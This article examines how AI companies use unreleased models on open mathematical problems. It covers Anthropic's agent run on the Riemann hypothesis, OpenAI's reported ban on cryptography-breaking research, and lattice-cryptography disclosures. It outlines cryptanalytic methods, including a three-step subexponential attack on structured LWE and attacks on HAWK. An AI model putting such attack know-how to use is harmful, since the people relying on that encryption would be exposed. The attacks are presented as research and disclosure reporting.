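# Why AI companies limit the use of their models on unsolved research problems, and what this means for disclosing capabilities

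## What AI companies have and have not asked of their researchers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable AI models, now use them for research in mathematics. In 2026 AI models answered questions that had been open for decades, and in one case for more than 150 years. Many of the answers came from versions that nobody outside the company could use. Many mathematicians want the companies to stop using AI for this research, and OpenAI has reportedly told its researchers not to work on one class of problems. Other people want the companies to continue and to publish the results, partly because a solved problem gives outsiders some idea of what a private model can do.

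### Basic terms

An *open problem* is a research question to which nobody has published an answer. Exam and contest questions are not open, because whoever set them already has the solution. Axios' *AI is changing math* mentions that earlier Google DeepMind systems reached medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which were hard but not open. An open problem is not necessarily hard, since some stay open only because few people have tried them. The problems in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* are of a tougher kind, as each had gone at least a decade with no progress on its main result.

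An *unreleased model* is one that a company uses internally but has not made available to the public. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports OpenAI's announcement on May 20, 2026, that one such model had found a counterexample to a geometric conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Some unreleased models are early versions of products. OpenAI's ten results came from an internal version of Astra, which the public now knows as GPT-6 Astra.

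An *AI agent* is a model that works towards a goal in steps. The model picks an action, such as running a short program. Software carries out the action and returns the output, which the model uses to pick its next action. A person sets the goal but does not approve each step. An agent can also start other agents, called subagents, and give each one part of the work.

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and symbols, and other mathematicians read them for mistakes. A *formal proof* spells out the argument in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. In a post on formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic compared this to checking a computation with a calculator, and noted that people can take months or years to understand a new result well enough to trust it. After a computer has checked a proof, people still have to make sure that the statement in Lean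 is the theorem they had in mind. A proof can also pass the check without anybody understanding why it works.

*Capability disclosure* means telling the public, a government or an evaluator (an outside body that tests models) what a model can do. Companies sometimes do this by pointing to problems their models have solved. OpenAI presented its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as evidence of how quickly its most advanced systems were improving, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

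### How a company runs a model on an open problem

Anthropic's attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026 is a good case to follow, because the company published the paper, the transcripts and an account of the method.

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and returns another. The inputs for which it returns zero, called its zeros, carry information about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros, except a well-understood set at the negative even numbers, have a real part of exactly 1/2. On a graph, these zeros would all lie on one vertical line, called the critical line. There are infinitely many of them, so checking them one at a time can't prove the conjecture. Before August, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line.

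According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, started the run with a short prompt. He told an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's model, to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. The model worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for running coding agents. At first it generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked.

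Sumner prompted Claude to try again, and this time it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. Together they ran 2,400 shell commands (text instructions to a computer's operating system), wrote hundreds of Python scripts, made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, along the lines of "keep going" or "believe in yourself". The two sessions used a total of 31 million output tokens, the word fragments a language model writes in. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* describes the two sessions as one, which makes it look as though the 60 subagents vetted the 650 failed ideas. In Anthropic's account, the failed ideas came before the subagents.

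The transcript in Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) shows one subagent, E2, in more detail. E2 ran for 3 hours and 34 minutes on the night of August 3 and made 53 tool calls, none of them to the internet. The Claude instance coordinating the session, not a human, wrote its brief, which asked E2 to develop a "negative index" idea for bounding the zeros off the critical line. That approach yielded nothing. E2 then used the same mathematical object in a different way and reached an intermediate result by a route the brief had not suggested.

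The run raised the proven share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. It relied largely on existing work. In 1973 Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the zeros that assumed the Riemann hypothesis. Recent papers, first by Aryan and then by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, made those techniques work without the assumption, and Claude combined them with a 2000 paper by Bombieri. The new step concerned a quadratic form, which is a rule that assigns a number to each function in some space. Zeros on the line give this form positive directions, and zeros off it give negative ones. Claude treated both together, then used an inequality that relates the rank of the form (roughly, the number of independent directions in which it does not vanish) to averages that mathematicians can compute from the primes.

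Claude, in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, states the theorem more exactly. Take the zeros whose imaginary part lies between T and 2T. Let N be their number, counting a repeated zero as often as it repeats, and let N* be the number of distinct zeros among them that lie on the critical line. Then, as T goes to infinity,

lim inf N*/N ≥ 2/3,

and an optimized version of the argument raises the constant from 2/3 to 0.6725, which is where the 67.2% comes from. Both constants were already familiar for simple (unrepeated) zeros, but only to people willing to assume the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's proof does not assume it.

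Organizing the checks took longer than writing the prompt. Subagents reviewed the proofs, searched for counterexamples, re-proved the result from scratch and downloaded 54 papers to see whether it was already known. Claude then wrote the paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, two Anthropic mathematicians, did so and wrote a shorter note for experts. Outside specialists Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston also examined the paper on short notice; Goldston had co-written some of the work the proof relies on. Meanwhile, Eric Easley, another Anthropic employee, worked with Claude to produce a Lean version, which passes comparator, a standard validation tool.

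James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that this result seemed to provide one. But Maynard saw no path from these methods to the hypothesis itself. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would allow exceptions, because exceptions that are sparse enough make up 0% of an infinite set. Alpöge still proved the hypothesis in November, working with Claude. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the proof takes up more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge shared millions of lines of Lean code for it.

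The August run also shows why it might be hard to restrict such attempts. Somebody with no training in the field started it with one request, so a rule addressed only to a company's mathematicians would have missed it. The run also produced a different theorem from the one Sumner had asked for. Even if a list of forbidden problems stops employees from attempting them, a model might still solve one while working on a related problem.

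### Instructions, limits and appeals

The claim that AI companies discourage the use of their models on open problems could refer to an instruction to staff, a limit on customers, or an appeal from outside the companies. These differ a lot in what they can prevent.

A company's managers can prevent its unreleased models from being used on an unsolved research problem by telling the staff who have access not to try, as long as those staff comply.

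A limit on customers applies to the public product. A company might refuse certain requests or keep its strongest model to itself. OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (September 21, 2026) that it was still working through the broader deployment of its mathematical capabilities. By then, a model it had begun training on August 28 had already resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems in internal use. OpenAI's staff used these abilities freely while customers had no access to them, so we can infer very little from such a limit about what a company asks of its researchers.

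Appeals from outside the companies are not binding. The clearest example is AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), in which a group of mathematicians ask companies to "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". Earlier in the same month, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration criticising the companies, which drew more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

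AGMAI's request is not company policy. AGMAI, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, advises OpenAI, which wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on the group's recommendations. Those recommendations were about how to release results. As Сизов (2026) noted in *OpenAI створює консультативну групу з математики*, OpenAI's announcement ruled out advice on how to pace its internal progress in mathematics, so whether to slow down was never part of the group's job.

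That difference between attempting and publishing also matters for company rules. A *restriction on attempts* is a rule or request not to run a model on certain open problems. It does not cover what a company does with results it already has, and a rule about announcements would still allow attempts. For example, Alpöge messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask about announcing the Riemann proof before making it public, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026). The attempt was already over, so Amodei's answer could affect only the announcement.

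### What is on record

Only one explicit instruction to staff is publicly known. On November 30, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems that might break cryptography, the mathematics that protects online payments and other data. The story is good evidence because it rests on an internal message that the outlet reviewed, but the instruction is not a published policy. OpenAI declined to comment and has not publicly confirmed it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'*), and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* also uses the word "reportedly".

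As reported, the instruction does not cover physics or the rest of mathematics, but its limits are not entirely clear. One of the ten results that OpenAI had published earlier in the year concerned the closest vector problem, a question about grids of points that the company itself described as related to post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand attack by quantum computers).

As of early December 2026, no known public document or interview shows Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind asking its researchers to avoid using models on open problems in general, whether in mathematics or physics.

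OpenAI's public statements, by contrast, support using its models on open problems. The company wrote alongside its ten results that "we also continue to evaluate our models on open research problems during development". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* in October that this work was disrupting mathematics, but said that it must go on because "the world deserves to understand how the universe works", as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman to Infuriated Mathematicians*. The closest that interview comes to a general discouragement concerns spending. According to the edited Chinese version, Huxiu's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), OpenAI keeps no internal ranking of who uses the most tokens, and heavy use counts against an employee at promotion. Yet the company let a team spend about $10 million of computing on a single proof to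 find out how far many agents could get by working together.

Anthropic has used Claude even for research on cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, which Anthropic's researchers found using Claude, and says the attacks did not affect any system in use. The paper came out four months before the report about OpenAI, so it cannot show what Anthropic asks of its staff now, but it is evidence against the idea that the companies had long shared a rule.

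There is less evidence about Google DeepMind. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher there, responded to the Fields medallists in September with a defence of AI mathematics, which Proofs and Prompts reprinted. Nguyen argued that mathematicians' idea of a valid proof has changed before, and that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces. This was one employee's opinion, first posted on a personal social media account, so it is weak evidence of company policy.

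Anthropic and OpenAI both ran large campaigns on open problems in 2026. In Anthropic's campaign, Claude found a better bound in August and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. According to Huxiu, OpenAI put hundreds of millions of dollars of computing into mathematics. The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that OpenAI released more than 300 results from an internal model in October.

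A broader rule could exist without outsiders knowing, because companies rarely publish what they tell their staff. Chen's message is known only because a news outlet saw it. But a general rule against attempting unsolved problems would be very hard to reconcile with how OpenAI and Anthropic behaved all year. A narrower rule covering a few sensitive subjects could easily coexist with campaigns of this size, and at OpenAI one apparently does.

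## The case for leaving some problems alone because the answer is dangerous

Most open problems in mathematics are safe to solve, but the security of bank transfers, private messages and software updates depends on nobody being able to solve a few of them. OpenAI's instruction to its staff concerns those few, reportedly because an answer could do damage by itself.

### What Mark Chen told OpenAI's staff

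In the message The Information reviewed, Chen warned that a breakthrough in breaking encryption could "melt the internet". According to Free Press Journal, he told staff to "tread carefully" and compared the danger with PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of the web. PHP's developers released emergency patches on October 21, and some organizations took their sites offline as attacks surged. Chen thought a break in cryptography could be worse.

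OpenAI's work on cryptography continues despite the instruction, as Stephanie Palazzolo, the reporter on the story, clarified. Staff must stop asking the models cryptography questions and stop using them for their own open-ended cryptography research. The areas Chen named include lattice cryptography, the basis of the newest encryption standards. OpenAI's remaining research on breaking encryption is now "need-to-know", so only people whose jobs require it may see it. Presumably, a small group at OpenAI still tries to break encryption.

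Because OpenAI refused to comment, it is unclear exactly how the rule is worded, when it took effect, who is exempt, and what happens to someone who ignores it. Faisal explains the rule by saying that the people who fix a weakness should hear about it first. That is a sensible reading, but Faisal does not attribute it to Chen.

### From a dangerous answer to a rule about attempts

Chen's reported words are a warning rather than a full argument. The argument behind them would probably go like this:

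1. A method for breaking a cipher is itself the attack.
2. Replacing a cipher takes years.
3. A finding can leak before everyone has replaced the cipher.
4. A rule about publication starts to work only once the dangerous method exists, so the limit has to fall on the attempt.

A criminal could use a fast way to factor large numbers, but not a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In July, Anthropic's researchers used Claude to find an attack on a signature scheme called HAWK that runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack is easy to check, because you can send people the code and let them see that it recovers keys and signs messages. But a thief could use the same code. Green added that smaller speed-ups are harder to check. They are also less useful to an attacker,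 so the premise that the answer is dangerous is true of complete breaks and much less true of partial ones.

There is good evidence that replacement is slow. NIST, the US standards agency, published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and governments have set deadlines for the switch that run to 2035, as Parekh (2026) noted. But Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, warned that people who rush to change keys or ciphers can make a mistake that exposes more data than the attack they fear.

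Chen's memo about secrecy leaked to a reporter, so the company should worry that an attack on encryption could leak too. A model is harder to secure than a paper in a safe, because a model that has found an attack once can probably find it again for anyone with access. The August run on the Riemann hypothesis showed that this person need not be a mathematician. Every employee who tries a cryptography problem out of curiosity might therefore create another copy of the attack in another set of logs.

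Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion that nobody should attempt these problems is too strong. The premises make a much better case for limiting who attempts them. A company could let a few people try under tight security and forbid everyone else, as the need-to-know condition appears to do.

### The mathematics that keeps data private

Public-key cryptography lets two strangers communicate secretly over a line that anyone can tap. Each person publishes one key and keeps another private. The system is secure if nobody can work out the private key from the public one in a reasonable time. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) stresses that this security depends on mathematical assumptions that nobody has proved. Cryptographers trust them because many clever people have tried to break them and failed. The most important assumptions concern three families of problems.

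RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The owner of a key picks two secret primes, each several hundred digits long, and publishes their product. A computer can multiply the primes almost instantly, but recovering them from the product takes far too long with any published method. Anyone who could do it quickly could read the owner's encrypted messages.

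The *discrete logarithm* problem is to recover a secret exponent from a remainder. Someone picks a prime p, a number g and a secret x, then publishes p, g and the remainder when g^x is divided by p. If p = 7 and g = 3, a remainder of 6 reveals that x = 3, because 3^3 = 27 leaves a remainder of 6. With large enough numbers, finding x becomes impractical. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses the same idea with points on a curve, which allows shorter keys.

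In the 1990s the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both of these problems quickly. Nobody has built one that large, but the prospect led cryptographers to a third family.

*Lattice problems* concern grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A common one is learning with errors, or LWE. Take a secret list of numbers s, a public table of random numbers A, and a list of small random errors e. Publish A and

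b = As + e (mod q),

where "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by q. The task is to find s. Without the errors, school algebra would do it. With them, the solver has to find the grid point closest to b, and the number of candidates is enormous.

To save space, designers often fill the table A with a repeating algebraic pattern. Cryptographers call the result a *structured* lattice. The pattern also makes the system faster, but it may give an attacker something to exploit. NIST's standards for agreeing on keys (ML-KEM) and for signatures (ML-DSA) both use structured lattices. Ryan says that Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already support or use ML-KEM.

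OpenAI's mass release of mathematical results in October 2026 alarmed cryptographers. The Information reported that some of the field's leading figures worried about what further advances of this kind might do to encryption. *A 'Mathpocalypse' is freaking out cyber and finance experts* (Roberts, 2026) quotes a cybersecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University as saying, "We might lose public key cryptography."

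Green had been much more optimistic in July. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking ciphers, since the world was already replacing its old ciphers and could still change which new ones it adopted. This optimism depended on AI not undermining all the hard problems at once, and the fear in October was that it might. Neither view had been proved, because nobody knows whether public-key cryptography is possible in principle against an attacker who is good enough at mathematics.

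### A problem on the borderline

A manager applying a rule against "problems that might break cryptography" has to predict what a theorem will be good for before anyone has proved it. Factoring large numbers is easy to classify, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is not.

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) concerns a type of logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each puzzle has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Solving it means finding values that satisfy every condition. Trying all the combinations takes about 2^n steps, and ETH is the conjecture that no method is dramatically better. Precisely, for some constant δ > 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with n variables in 2^(δn) steps. For decades theorists used ETH to show that other problems were hard. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted it.

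Nothing in that statement mentions encryption. Yet on November 21, less than four weeks later, the cryptographer Nigel Smart dated a document that turned the refutation into an attack on structured LWE. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, credits ChatGPT as the author, "with a lot of prompting". The method has three steps:

- Reduce the published numbers modulo a smaller number, which keeps only r bits of each but still identifies the secret with high probability, provided the errors are small.
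- Write the puzzle that remains as a network of true-or-false variables, with about m × n × r connections, where m is the number of samples and n the length of the secret.
- Evaluate that network with the theorem behind the ETH refutation.

The resulting running time is 2^(O(mnr/√log(mnr))). The √log(mnr) in the denominator makes the exponent grow slightly more slowly than the size of the network. For secrets made of zeros and ones with narrow enough errors, this makes the attack *subexponential*, meaning that as n grows, it eventually runs faster than any method whose running time is exponential in n.

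In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's parameters to calculate when the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. Even the better of its two versions tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to save any time. Smart also calls the document a derivation for review and not a practical attack.

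A cautious manager might have put ETH on a list of forbidden problems, since a faster way to solve logic puzzles can become a faster way to find cryptographic keys. That connection is real, but so far it hasn't proved dangerous. A ban would also have had a downside. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes how the refutation gives subexponential algorithms for a large class of other problems, such as finding the smallest set of points that touches every link in a network.

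The same difficulty arises with bigger questions. Knodel (2026) pointed out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that even a proof that P = NP (that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve) would matter to cryptography only if the resulting methods were efficient in practice. Another example is the closest vector problem, on which OpenAI published a result earlier in the year. The problem is to find the grid point nearest to a given point, and LWE is a special version of it. If Chen's instruction covers lattices, as reported, OpenAI's project might now be off limits to most of the people who could have started it.

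### Claude's lattice result and the US standards

On the evening that Chen's instruction became public, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, reporting results that unreleased Claude models had found. Faisal described the results as a theoretical crack in post-quantum cryptography. Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said that some other weaknesses they had discovered did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. This does not contradict Faisal's description, because the two statements concern different weaknesses.

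The most careful account of the papers is *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG is a panel of cryptographers, several of whom had seen the results since November 16. Claude's main result is a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. When the number of components in the structure stays fixed, its running time is n^(O(log n)), where n is the size of each component. This grows far more slowly than the exponential running time cryptographers had expected, and the difference would matter a great deal if designers made their systems safer by increasing n.

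ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and add more components, which greatly increases the number of steps the new attack needs. The formula n^(log n) understates that number because it leaves out a factor in the exponent that depends on the number of components. Without that factor, n = 256 gives 2^64 steps (using base-2 logarithms), which large computing facilities can manage. CIRG estimated that attacking the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, and called the scale "galactic". The best earlier attacks were already impractical, and this one needs much more computation.

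Claude found a weakness in the theory behind the standards, but the standards as people use them remain unbroken. Anthropic (2026) described the private weaknesses that the companies announced in December as unrelated to the lattice papers. The July attack on HAWK adds to the confusion because it significantly weakened a real post-quantum scheme, but HAWK was a candidate rather than an adopted standard.

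"Unaffected" describes only the present. CIRG considered it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, but could not say whether they would affect practical systems. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, choosing the highest security level an application can support, and combining schemes that depend on different mathematics. Ryan advised people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, but thought experts should reassess how strong the keys are.

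### What the companies disclosed in December, and what they withheld

The US government spoke first, on December 2, when the National Security Agency told owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Hale, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the advice came a month before a January 1 deadline under CNSA 2.0, the agency's list of approved algorithms. In a separate statement, US cybersecurity agencies judged that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (EconoTimes, *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). Amazon, Apple,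 Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined the two AI companies that day in backing the guidance (Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026).

On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they were the source of the discoveries. They wrote in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They had promptly reported these to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Both companies are also moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

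The companies named no algorithm and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and recommend the post-quantum standards because these use different mathematics, which suggests that the older public-key systems are affected. But the companies have not confirmed this, and outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are.

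Observers drew different conclusions from the same text. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, took it as a strong sign that encryption is not about to collapse. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, stressed that current systems are less secure than people thought and will stay secure for less time. Both could well be right, since Johnson is writing about the next few months and Zvi about the next few years.

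By early December the public had heard about four sets of results, which news reports sometimes ran together:

| Finding | What the public can see | Effect on the US post-quantum standards |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on HAWK and a shortened version of the cipher AES (Anthropic, July) | The methods | None, as HAWK is not one of the standards |
| Attack on structured LWE using the ETH refutation (Smart, November) | The full derivation | Similar mathematics, but no practical attack |
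| Quantum algorithm for structured lattices (Anthropic, November) | Four papers and an outside review | Weakens the theory, at a cost far out of reach |
| Weaknesses in cryptography now in use (OpenAI and Anthropic, December) | That they exist, and the remedy | None, according to the companies |

OpenAI signed the joint statement, which defends testing models on cryptography, five days after news broke that Chen had told the company's researchers to stop. The need-to-know condition would explain this, since a small group would test the models while everyone else left the subject alone. OpenAI may also have issued the rule because it found a weakness and was alarmed, but the companies have withheld the dates needed to check this.

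### Telling the repairers first when there is no patch

Security researchers have a routine for dangerous findings called *coordinated disclosure*. Whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can repair it, gives them time to prepare a fix, and then tells the public. This suits a flaw like the one in PHP2Shell, because one group of developers maintains PHP and could write a patch, which website owners could then install.

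A weakness in mathematics fits this routine badly. Factoring has no maintainer to notify, and no patch can make an easy problem hard again, so the only repair is to replace the cipher in every browser, bank terminal and server that uses it. That requires telling thousands of organizations, and any that learn the details could leak them. Even a complete replacement doesn't protect old messages, because someone who recorded them in encrypted form can still read them once the method is out. Ryan says this is why key-agreement systems are moving to post-quantum methods before signature systems are.

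CIRG exists partly to fill this gap. GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026) says the group advises researchers on how to disclose an advance and reach the people it affects. The lattice papers were its first public case. Anthropic shared them privately on November 16 and published them two weeks later, together with an independent assessment that included guidance for users. This was coordinated disclosure with reviewers in place of a vendor, and it worked reasonably well for a result with no practical effect.

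Rumours still spread. Knodel recounts that *Nature* ran a story on November 26 speculating about a devastating breakthrough, and that CIRG's new website, which promised a statement, made people more nervous. The rumours may not have started with a leak. In Zvi's view, much of the early talk came from misreading the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that AI companies were "sitting on one or more bombshells". Either way, rumours are a real drawback of delay, especially because a rumour that an attack exists can prompt a rival to look for it.

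With the December findings, the companies instead published the remedy and kept the flaw secret. Organizations can switch to ML-KEM without knowing what is wrong with the system they are leaving. This works only because a tested replacement already exists, so the timing was lucky. If a model broke ML-KEM next year, the companies would have much less to recommend. CIRG therefore urged NIST to standardize more public-key systems with different designs, even if they are less efficient.

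### Objections to leaving the problems alone

People trust a cipher because it has survived attacks, so if researchers stop attacking ciphers, they also stop learning which ones are safe. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts caution about disclosure but opposes slowing discovery. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which may give her a commercial interest in the question, though the argument does not depend on it.

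The lattice papers support Goldwasser's view. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks on unstructured lattices, and CIRG treated this as "meaningful evidence" that systems built on them are secure. The group also asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each, evidence that nobody can supply without attempting the attacks.

OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to take several more years to migrate, and they moved to 2027 after their own models found the weaknesses. A defender of the restriction can reply that governments had been urging people to migrate since well before December, so in principle nobody needed an attack in hand to hurry. But if two companies that understood the risk unusually well were still waiting, a general warning was probably not going to move everybody else. A better reply is that a need-to-know team can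 still look for weaknesses, although OpenAI then loses the help of curious employees outside that team, who might have found things it missed.

Other groups are searching for the same kinds of results. OpenAI and Anthropic found their weaknesses separately, and Claude refuted ETH as well, in its own preprint. Two security firms found PHP2Shell independently. Both used AI models, according to Free Press Journal, and one used an OpenAI model. People outside the big companies publish in the area too. In October, *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) gave new algorithms for growing versions of all seven lattice schemes in the third round of NIST's competition. With this many searchers, one company's restraint might delay a discovery by months, and a hostile government would feel no obligation to hold back.

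Even a delay of months still helps during a migration. If the most exposed systems finish moving in 2027, an attack that arrives in 2028 does much less harm than one that arrives now. A restriction also leaves fewer places where someone could steal a finished attack, which may be easier than discovering one. The benefit depends on how far ahead the company is. If OpenAI's models were years ahead of everyone else's, leaving a problem alone could delay an attack for years. Anthropic found weaknesses at around the same time, so the benefit is probably small, and it shrinks as other developers catch up.

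The hardest objection to answer is about the power this gives two companies and the US government, which now know how to weaken cryptography that other people still use. The NSA protects American systems, but it also collects foreign intelligence, and an attack that nobody else knows about would help it do so. The government helped decide what to disclose, a role it has sometimes sought with academic cryptography papers. A bank in Brazil or a ministry in India has to take the companies' word that there is no immediate threat, and the joint statement does not mention notifying any other government.

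This objection supports leaving some problems alone, because if nobody finds the method, nobody has the power. It counts against searching in secret, which is closer to what OpenAI reportedly does. Chen's rule keeps most employees away from the subject while a smaller group continues, so fewer people would know about any attack and fewer could object to how it was used. The companies can answer that they told everybody the remedy, and that the advantage runs out as people switch. That is a fair answer for future messages, but not for those already recorded. Outside review would help. CIRG reviewed the lattice papers, and its members could examine the private findings in confidence and say publicly whether the reassurances are accurate. The companies mention consulting the government in their statement, but not independent cryptographers.

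## The case mathematicians make against tests on private models

The danger to encryption gives companies a reason to avoid a few problems. Many mathematicians also object when companies attempt problems whose answers could hurt nobody. They think the way companies solve these problems harms mathematics, even when the answers are correct.

### AGMAI's request and who supports it

On September 29, 2026, AGMAI, the group that advises OpenAI, published recommendations on how companies should release mathematical results. Before giving any of them, its members wrote that they did not endorse testing advanced problems on models that "remain inaccessible to the broader scientific community", and they asked companies to stop.

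The group has nine members, including the physicist Edward Witten and the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer. According to AGMAI's website, OpenAI first approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they formed an independent, unpaid group instead. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) added that members had signed nothing limiting what they could say in public except confidentiality requirements. The request is good evidence of their independence, because OpenAI had said it did not want advice on the pace of its work.

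Before writing its recommendations, AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. The survey was about a specific situation, in which OpenAI had announced that many results existed without giving details. AGMAI wrote that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported what it later recommended.

This is weak evidence that mathematicians want the tests to stop, because the survey was about releasing results. A plurality can also be less than half. Respondents had about a week to reply, and replying was voluntary, so people with strong opinions were probably overrepresented. Hairer also admits that the nine members "clearly don't form a representative sample".

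The Fields medallists' declaration is better evidence of how widely mathematicians share the worry. Nearly 8,000 had endorsed it by September 22, according to Hairer, who also signed it. But that total includes only supporters, and the line Hairer quotes from the end of the declaration calls for people to address the issues "urgently", which is much vaguer than asking companies to stop. Thousands of mathematicians dislike what the companies are doing, but nobody has measured how many want them to stop.

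The Association for Human Mathematics goes further than AGMAI. On October 6, OpenAI released a repository of more than 700 files. The next day, in its *Statements* (2026), the association accused the company of ignoring AGMAI's "central premise" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. "Central premise" is a bit strong. AGMAI put the request first, but it wrote the rest of the document for companies that carry on anyway, and one of its principles is that they should release significant results as soon as possible.

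### Proofs that nobody can explain

Mathematicians expect anyone who writes a paper to understand its argument, check it personally and take full responsibility for it. AGMAI calls this one of the field's most important norms. Mathematicians who prove major results also give talks about them and answer colleagues' questions. Someone who prompts a model can skip all of this and still get a correct proof.

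If a company then publishes the proof, other people still have a lot of work to do. The 25 medallists described this work in their declaration, which 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) summarizes in Chinese. Mathematicians present a new result to one another, discuss it and keep simplifying it until a graduate student or even an undergraduate can learn it from a textbook. Some ideas take decades or centuries to become widely used tools. The medallists wrote that solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding, which is harder to measure. They warned that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

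Baker (2026) points out in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that developing powerful new theories once required the ability to think like a mathematician, so people could value one as a sign of the other without asking which they really wanted. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, similarly said in an August talk that mathematicians could rely on outcomes alone until people found "a way to automate outcomes without process", according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026).

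Tao divides mathematical problem solving into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. AI has made the first step much faster, and formal proofs help with the second, but people still need time to digest a proof. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. Until somebody extracts a shorter argument, most mathematicians will know that the hypothesis is true but not understand why.

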